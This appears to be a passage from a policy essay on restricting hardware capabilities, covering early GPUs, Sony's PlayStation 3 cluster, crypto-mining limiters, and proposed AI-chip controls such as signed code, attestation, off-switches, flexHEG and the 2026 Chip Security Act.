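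AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the modern boom in neural networks, was trained in 2012 on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. Most of the 330 machines used to train Pluralis-8B also had consumer GPUs. Nobody had to bypass a restriction in either case, because Nvidia had made its gaming cards programmable and provided the software for using them this way.

### Early graphics chips

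The first graphics chips were much more restricted. *A Survey of General-Purpose Computation on Graphics Hardware* (Owens, Luebke and colleagues, 2007) describes them as a fixed series of drawing steps that could output only 8 bits per colour, a whole number from 0 to 255. Chipmakers had no reason to add circuits for other work, but they were not trying to prevent it.

In 2001 Larsen and McAllister multiplied matrices on such hardware by treating the matrices as pictures. The chip could multiply the brightness of two images and add the result to a third, and repeating this is enough to compute a matrix product. Take the product of two small matrices, one with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and the other with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8):

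| Step | Calculation | First row of result | Second row of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first column (1, 3) times first row (5, 6) | 5, 6 | 15, 18 |
| 2 | second column (2, 4) times second row (7, 8) | 14, 16 | 28, 32 |
| Sum | add the two pictures | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

The chip performs each step of the multiplication by drawing once, and no value in the final picture can exceed 255. In a product of matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each entry is the sum of 1,000 smaller products. For that sum to stay within 255, the smaller products can average only about a quarter, which is less than the smallest step in brightness that the chip can store. In *Fast matrix multiplies using graphics hardware*, Larsen and McAllister (2001) acknowledged that limited precision made their method impractical for the time being and called it "a technique ready for technology on the horizon".

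Owens and colleagues also mention that in 2000 Peercy and others showed that the fixed drawing steps, repeated often enough, could carry out any program in RenderMan, the language Pixar used to describe how surfaces look. But the demonstration ran on a simulated chip with floating-point arithmetic that real graphics chips lacked. Like the universal machines discussed earlier, the device was far more general than it looked, but nobody could use that generality in practice.

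In 2002 ATI's Radeon 9700 led the move to floating-point numbers for calculating pixels. That year Thompson, Hahn and Oskin ran matrix multiplication and the logic puzzle 3-SAT on a graphics card (*Using Modern Graphics Architectures for General-Purpose Computing*, 2002). Owens and colleagues report that the card showed the potential to beat an ordinary processor on large matrices.

Researchers had found a use for restricted chips, but chipmakers ended the restriction by making the next generation more flexible. They did so mainly because programmable lighting looked more realistic than a few built-in effects. Other limits lasted longer. In 2007 Owens and colleagues still considered graphics chips a poor choice for cryptography because they lacked whole-number arithmetic, and some scientists could not use them because they lacked double precision.

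### The PlayStation 3 cluster

Sony at first allowed owners of its PlayStation 3 console to install another operating system, which turned a games machine into a general-purpose computer. Japan had already restricted exports of the PlayStation 2 over fears about missile guidance, and the US Air Force went on to link PlayStation 3s into a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster. *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010) counts 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors and 168 GPUs, while *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read correct input* (Graham, 2010) counts 1,716 consoles.

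Orland (2010) reports that the cluster cost $2 million in total and had a speed of 500 trillion floating-point operations a second, or $4,000 per trillion. Eight H100s would now be slightly faster using only their ordinary cores. Clusters of ordinary machines had undermined the export limits of the 1990s in a similar way, though in this case the buyer was the American government.

Sony had already withdrawn the feature by the time the Air Force opened the cluster in December 2010. PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010) announced that an update on 1 April would disable it because of "security concerns". The slimmer consoles on sale since September 2009 had never had it. Owners could decline the update, but PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware 3.21 Coming April 1st* (2010) warned that they would then not be able to sign in to Sony's online network.

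Sony's update was a serious loss for hobbyists who ran Linux on the PlayStation 3 and also played games online, because they had to give up one or the other. It put less pressure on the Air Force, whose supercomputer built from the consoles didn't need Sony's network and could keep the old firmware. The Air Force would still have had trouble finding suitable replacements for broken consoles.

### Devices that stayed restricted

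Bitcoin pays miners to run a hash function, as Ethereum did until 2022, but Bitcoin's function needs very little memory and so suits a fixed-function chip. Companies have sold chips that do nothing else since 2013. Each chip contains many copies of one circuit, which hashes a short block of data twice, checks whether the result is small enough, changes a counter and tries again. The chip has no instructions for a user to replace. It can mine other currencies that use the same hash function, but it could not mine Ethereum and cannot multiply matrices for a language model.

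Owners of Bitcoin mining chips have had good reason to look for another use for them. Newer chips make old ones unprofitable within a few years, leaving warehouses full of machines that cost more to run than they earn. When several Bitcoin companies moved into AI from 2024 onwards, they kept their buildings and power connections but had to buy GPUs. If the old chips had been able to run AI at even a tenth of a GPU's speed, some of those companies would surely have tried it.

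The HC1, a 2026 chip with Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, is a product of the same kind. It is too new for its record to mean much, and few people have a motive to defeat its restriction to one model, since they can run other models on an ordinary GPU. The design would also create a problem for regulators if the model were later found to be dangerous, because no software update could remove it from the chip.

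### How long the restrictions held

| Restriction | Layer | Time it held | Cause of failure | Who had the incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early graphics chips limited to drawing | circuits never built | until about 2001 | researchers turned arithmetic into drawing, then makers added programmable circuits | researchers and game developers |
| Spare cores in AMD's Phenom II | circuits disabled | less than a year | some motherboards could switch them on | PC owners |
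| Idle circuits in Nvidia's H20 | circuits disabled | since 2024 | no known failure | Chinese AI developers |
| First mining limiter | driver and firmware | 19 days | Nvidia released a driver without it | Ethereum miners |
| Revised mining limiter | driver and firmware | 3 months in full, about a year in part | makers of mining software defeated it | Ethereum miners |
| No other operating system on the PlayStation 3 | firmware update | never applied to owners who declined it | the update was optional | hobbyists and the US Air Force |
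| No GeForce drivers in data centres | licence | since 2017, but compliance is unknown | no technical barrier | firms wanting cheap computing |
| Bitcoin chips | circuits never built | since 2013 | no known failure | owners of outdated machines |
| HC1 | circuits never built | since 2026 | no known failure | hardly anyone |

These cases suggest that when a chip can do a job at full speed and only software prevents it, someone with a financial motive is likely to find a way around the software, or the maker may remove the restriction by mistake. Missing circuits are a much stronger barrier, but only in the chips that lack them. The early graphics chips never became easy to program, but the next generation was, and customers bought that instead.

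The table cannot show how often restrictions fail, because it lists famous cases, and the press covers failures more than restrictions that hold. Suppose companies sell 100 restricted products and customers defeat the restrictions on 10. If the press covers nine of those 10 but only two of the other 90, a reader who counts the stories would conclude that 82% of restrictions fail, when the true figure is 10%. Tom's Hardware has reported that the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China, has limiters on both AI and mining. The press would cover a successful attack on those limiters but not another year without one.

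Many restrictions survive because nobody has tried to defeat them, which biases the evidence in the other direction, and the HC1's may be one of them. The most informative survivors are those that people badly wanted to defeat. In the table, only the restrictions on the Bitcoin chips and the H20 clearly qualify, and the H20 has been on sale for only a short time.

Owners of AI chips would have a stronger incentive to defeat a limiter than owners of Nvidia's gaming cards did. At the rent of $2.74 an hour used earlier, an H100 brings in about $66 a day, so a limiter that halved its output would cost the owner about $33 a day. Halving the output of an RTX 3060 cost its owner about $2.50 a day. On the other hand, Nvidia had no way to inspect the millions of gaming cards in people's homes, and it made money whether gamers or miners bought them. A regulator would deal with far fewer owners, many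 of them large companies with a lot to lose if an inspector caught them.

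## Can hardware run only authorised programs?

Nvidia's mining limiter slowed only the algorithms on its list. A chip with an allow-list instead blocks every program that is not on the list, including programs that nobody has written yet.

The argument against hardware bans assumes that users can load any program, and hardware that runs only authorised programs removes that freedom. Its circuits are still universal, but the chip will not start an emulator that isn't on the approved list. The chip only has to check that a program is identical to an approved one, so Rice's theorem is not an obstacle.

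Owners of games consoles accept the wait for new programs because they mostly run finished products. An AI developer may change its code many times a day, so most proposals for AI chips would authorise a chip to run for a fixed period, perform a certain amount of computation, or run any program that follows a set of rules, instead of listing individual programs.

### Signed code

A list stored inside the chip would soon be out of date. Instead, the approving authority gives each approved program a digital signature, which the chip can check by itself. The signature depends on the program's fingerprint, a number that a hash function computes from the whole program. In this toy version, the authority has a secret number, 7, and everybody knows two others, 3 and 33:

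1. The program's fingerprint is 4. The authority computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, which is the signature.
2. The chip receives the program and the signature. It computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4.
3. The chip computes the program's fingerprint for itself. This is also 4, so the chip runs the program.

An altered program would almost certainly have a different fingerprint, and whoever altered it could not make a matching signature without the secret number. With numbers this small, anybody could work out the 7, but real systems use numbers with hundreds of digits.

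Checking a program achieves little if an unchecked one already controls the chip. Secure boot addresses this with a small program, built permanently into the chip, that checks the firmware's signature before starting it. Some chips also store a version number and reject older firmware even if its signature is genuine. This guards against mistakes like Nvidia's accidental release of its developer driver, but only on devices that have already installed a newer version.

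According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the H100 has secure boot, with keys that Nvidia fuses into each chip at the factory. Secure boot checks only the firmware, so once the chip has started, its owner can run any program on it.

### Attestation

A regulator may also want to know what software a chip is running, which it can check through attestation. The regulator sends the chip a random number. The chip combines that number with fingerprints of its firmware and software, and signs the resulting report with a key that never leaves the chip. The random number shows that the report is new, since an old report would contain a different one.

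The H100 can do this too. Nvidia designed the feature for cloud customers who want to be sure that the cloud company cannot read their data. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using similar features to build trustworthy records of how a developer trained a model (Petrie and Aarne, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, 2025). But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that the protection did not yet extend to jobs spread over several GPUs, and a frontier training run uses tens of thousands.

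Attestation also restricts nothing by itself. A developer who does not want to report a training run can use other software and send no report. Attestation becomes a restriction only when the developer needs a good report to get something, such as permission to keep using the chip.

### Licences that run out

That permission could be a licence with a limit, like the yearly tokens that activated Hewlett-Packard's encryption units. The chip produces a random number, the authority signs it together with an allowance, and the chip checks the signature and starts counting down the allowance. The owner must get another licence before it reaches zero.

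At zero, the chip could slow down instead of stopping. Under Offline Licensing, a scheme described by researchers at RAND, an American think tank, it would run at 1% of its normal speed. That would stretch the example training run from 96 days to 26 years. Intel On Demand already uses a similar method to unlock processor features for paying customers.

The allowance can be a length of time or a number of operations. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. If a regulator granted each chip that many operations, 30,000 chips could complete 93% of the 10²⁶ FLOP run on one licence each. A metered licence therefore limits training only if the regulator also knows how many chips are working together.

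### Off-switches spread through the chip

A licence check in one corner of a chip gives an evader a single target. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block checks licences independently, keeps its own allowance and controls a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. When the allowance runs out, the block halts that circuitry, and the resulting errors make the chip useless.

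A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical interference, and that the blocks would be spread across the chip with no hardened boundary to protect them.

The blocks would not examine the program, so an owner with a valid licence could run anything. The scheme would control only who may use a chip and for how long.

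### A second processor that checks the first

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would let a chip enforce rules about the work itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, and Petrie and Aarne developed the engineering for ARIA, a British government research agency. The design has three main parts:

- A guarantee processor is a small computer beside the accelerator that checks whether its work follows the rules.
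- A secure enclosure surrounds both of them. If somebody tries to open it, it either leaves visible evidence or permanently disables the accelerator.
- An interlock sits on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator.

A chip's owner may be able to falsify the readings that telemetry classifiers use. The interlock addresses this problem because its guarantee processor sees the traffic directly and does not have to rely on the accelerator's own reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the network card that already connects accelerators to the rest of a data centre. They estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Encrypting all traffic to main memory would take about 11%, which is a reason to keep the memory inside the enclosure.

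One accelerator's share of a training run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication, so seeing the traffic isn't enough to understand it. Petrie and Aarne propose making the developer declare a compute graph, which lists every operation and the data that passes between operations. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance if the work has a fixed sequence of steps. Models that choose between experts depending on the input have no fixed sequence, so their developers would declare each operation as it happened. Declaring operations this way also avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem, because the processor records what a program did and never has to predict it.

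A developer might make a false declaration, so the guarantee processor would repeat randomly chosen calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be powerful enough to check one of the 192 cores on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecks one operation in 192, it will probably miss a single false declaration, but the chance of missing all of 1,000 is (191/192)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.5%. At their rough estimate of ten operations a second per accelerator, 1,000 operations take less than two minutes.

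Storing the graph is harder. At a kilobyte per operation, the 30,000 chips in the example run would produce 300 megabytes a second, or about 2.5 million gigabytes over 96 days, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the checking among themselves and keep summaries.

### Counting operations across many chips

Enforcing a limit on total training computation requires much less information, but the chips must not count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, when the correct total is 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each chip keeps a separate entry for every chip whose work may have affected its data, and updates an entry only when it receives a higher figure.

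| Step | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

The total of 3,000 is correct. A log for a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which a fast data-centre link could send in less than a millisecond.

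The count would be useless if a developer could export a half-trained model and re-import it as new data with a count of zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest that data from outside should either have an auditor's approval or be held for about three months. With a cap of 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten runs with nine waits between them, which add up to about 27 months. That is a long delay in AI, but it would not prevent the training.

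Other proposals would use hardware mainly to report how it was used. O'Gara and colleagues' *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers how chips could prove how much computation a training run used, how the cluster was connected and where it was located. A developer could then show compliance without revealing the model. The same hardware could also enforce rules, but the paper presents open research questions rather than a finished design.

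### What exists and what is on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. For "currently deployable" mechanisms, working systems exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no new research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The table gives the paper's ratings for the mechanisms that bear on authorisation.

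| Mechanism | What exists | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and licensing built on commercial features | signed firmware and attestation on the H100 | near-term |
| The same, secure against a hostile government | nothing | requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant operation counting | ordinary performance counters, meant for debugging | requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | early prototypes without full security | requires R&D |
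| Embedded off-switches | a published circuit design | requires R&D |
| Training runs that need several parties' signatures | nothing | speculative |

One flexHEG prototype measures power use. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described another, made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit. They said it was not meant to satisfy all their security requirements. The mechanisms rated as deployable are mostly administrative, such as inspections, export controls and cloud companies' billing records. The ratings are based on published documents, so they would not cover anything a chipmaker or an intelligence agency has developed in private.

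### Approved programs that run other programs

Even a perfect allow-list leaves the gap that `find` and `mkdir` illustrated, because a signature does not cover the input to an approved program. A more practical example is an interpreter, a program that reads instructions and carries them out. If a chip's list includes an interpreter for the programming language Python, anybody can run their own Python program on the chip, which checks only the interpreter.

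Apple has dealt with this problem on the iPhone for years. Its rules limit what code an app may download after review, and they barred emulators of old games consoles until April 2024. Since then, owners have been able to use approved emulators to play games that Apple never reviewed.

Training a model through `find` and `mkdir` would be hopelessly slow, but an approved program designed for AI would avoid that slowdown. PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models, takes a developer's description of a model and calls ready-made routines for the arithmetic. Suppose reading the instruction "multiply these two matrices" takes 10,000 operations. If each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the multiplication itself takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. Reading the instruction adds less than a ten-millionth to the work, so an allow-list containing PyTorch would let developers train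 almost any model at nearly full speed.

The authority could approve only finished applications, such as a chat service with one specified model. This would work for a company that sells access to a model, but not for one that develops models. The approval would have to cover the weights as well as the code, because a program that accepts any weights can also carry out the forward-only training described earlier.

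Petrie and Aarne suggest a more flexible answer, a toolkit that can express only permitted work. The toolkit might require developers to state a model's size at the start, or it might omit loops whose length depends on the data. Without such loops, every program finishes after a number of steps that the checker can calculate in advance, so the toolkit alone is not universal. But an ordinary computer beside the accelerator could supply the missing loop by submitting one short program after another, as with the HC1. Training doesn't need such loops anyway, because the developer can fix the number of updates beforehand. Most of the restriction would therefore come from the stated sizes and a count kept across submissions.

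Alternatively, the guarantee processor could let any program run and check its operations. If the hardware worked, it would reliably detect when a program used more computation than the rules allowed. A rule against a particular purpose, such as training, would be harder to enforce, because the processor would again have to recognise training from arithmetic that inference also uses.

### Tampering, design time and old chips

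All these schemes have to withstand attacks by an owner who has physical access to the chip. Petrie and Aarne think that governments can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, though nobody has a good estimate of the cost per device. In April 2025, only four products had the top rating under the main American standard for tamper resistance. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts from one Nvidia B200.

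The cost per device matters more than whether tampering is possible. If defeating each chip's enclosure cost $10,000, preparing 30,000 chips would cost $300 million, more than the $190 million in rent for the example run. If a single bypass worked on every chip, as Nvidia's faulty driver did, the cost per chip would be close to zero. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, but should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and leave evidence that inspectors can find when a government tampers with its own chips. This seems a sensible standard for a treaty with inspections, but it does little about smuggled chips that no inspector will see.

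New hardware also takes years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would displace the old ones between the middle of 2030 and late 2034.

The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 have no guarantee processor or embedded off-switch. If 1% of them escaped control, those 160,000 could finish the example run in 18 days. The existing chips will fall behind the frontier but will still be able to train a model of that size. A replacement network card could bring some existing machines under control sooner, and new firmware could do so sooner still. However, a separate part is easier to remove than a circuit inside the chip,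 and firmware changes need the chipmaker's signature.

### Who holds the keys?

A working allow-list gives great power to whoever signs the programs, so Doctorow objects when that is someone other than the owner. But in his 2012 talk he welcomed secure boot where owners choose whose signatures to trust, because it can then warn them about spyware.

Nvidia made a similar case in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected back doors in the H20. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that Nvidia's chips did not have kill switches and should not. He argued that hackers and hostile governments would eventually exploit any such built-in control, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as services that find a lost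 phone. Nvidia had a commercial motive, since Chinese customers would be unlikely to buy a chip that Washington could switch off, but the security argument does not depend on that motive. Someone with a leaked signing key could unlock every chip that accepts it. In Petrie's off-switch design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the only remedy would be to make new chips.

Proponents have tried to design around these objections. Petrie and colleagues propose that anyone should be able to inspect the hardware and its rules, and that the hardware should send no information out without the owner's permission and review. It could work with no outside connection. No single government would control the rules, because each update would need signatures from *k* out of *n* parties.

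Choosing *k* is difficult. If an update needs four signatures out of five, one or two governments cannot impose a new restriction, but any two can block an update. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might stop working unless they install an update regularly, say every three months. Two governments could then switch off everybody's chips by refusing to sign. To prevent this, the chips could always return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a maximum cluster size. This would protect owners from ever-tighter restrictions, but the regulator might be able to enforce only the basic rules.

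None of this can satisfy Doctorow's demand that owners should be able to overrule their machines, because a guarantee that the owner can cancel is worthless to anyone else. The better reply to him is that data-centre accelerators differ from phones and hearing aids. A few large companies own most of these chips, and some of them might welcome a way to prove that they and their rivals are keeping to an agreement. This reply would be much weaker if the rules spread to gaming cards, and it does not address the concerns of a country that must import all its chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the politics of remote disablement as a bigger obstacle than the engineering.

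### American legislation in December 2026

The bill closest to these ideas is the Chip Security Act, which deals with where chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether anyone had diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the customer's site would count, so the department could satisfy the act without changing the chips. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the text does not require the audits to be random, and predictable audits would give smugglers time to prepare.

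Newsroom America reports that Nvidia privately said the measures were feasible but never put this in writing. The strictest option uses a signal from the chip itself and relies on the speed of light to limit how far away the chip can be. If a trusted server sends a chip a question and gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

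On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the act and the two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal notes that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text had not appeared by 5 December. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

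Nvidia has already moved some way from its 2025 position. On 30 November it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software to buy its chips, so for them the software is not really optional. The software can track processors for American government audits. Like the audits and signals in the Chip Security Act, this tracking lets officials locate a chip but does not restrict which programs its operator runs.
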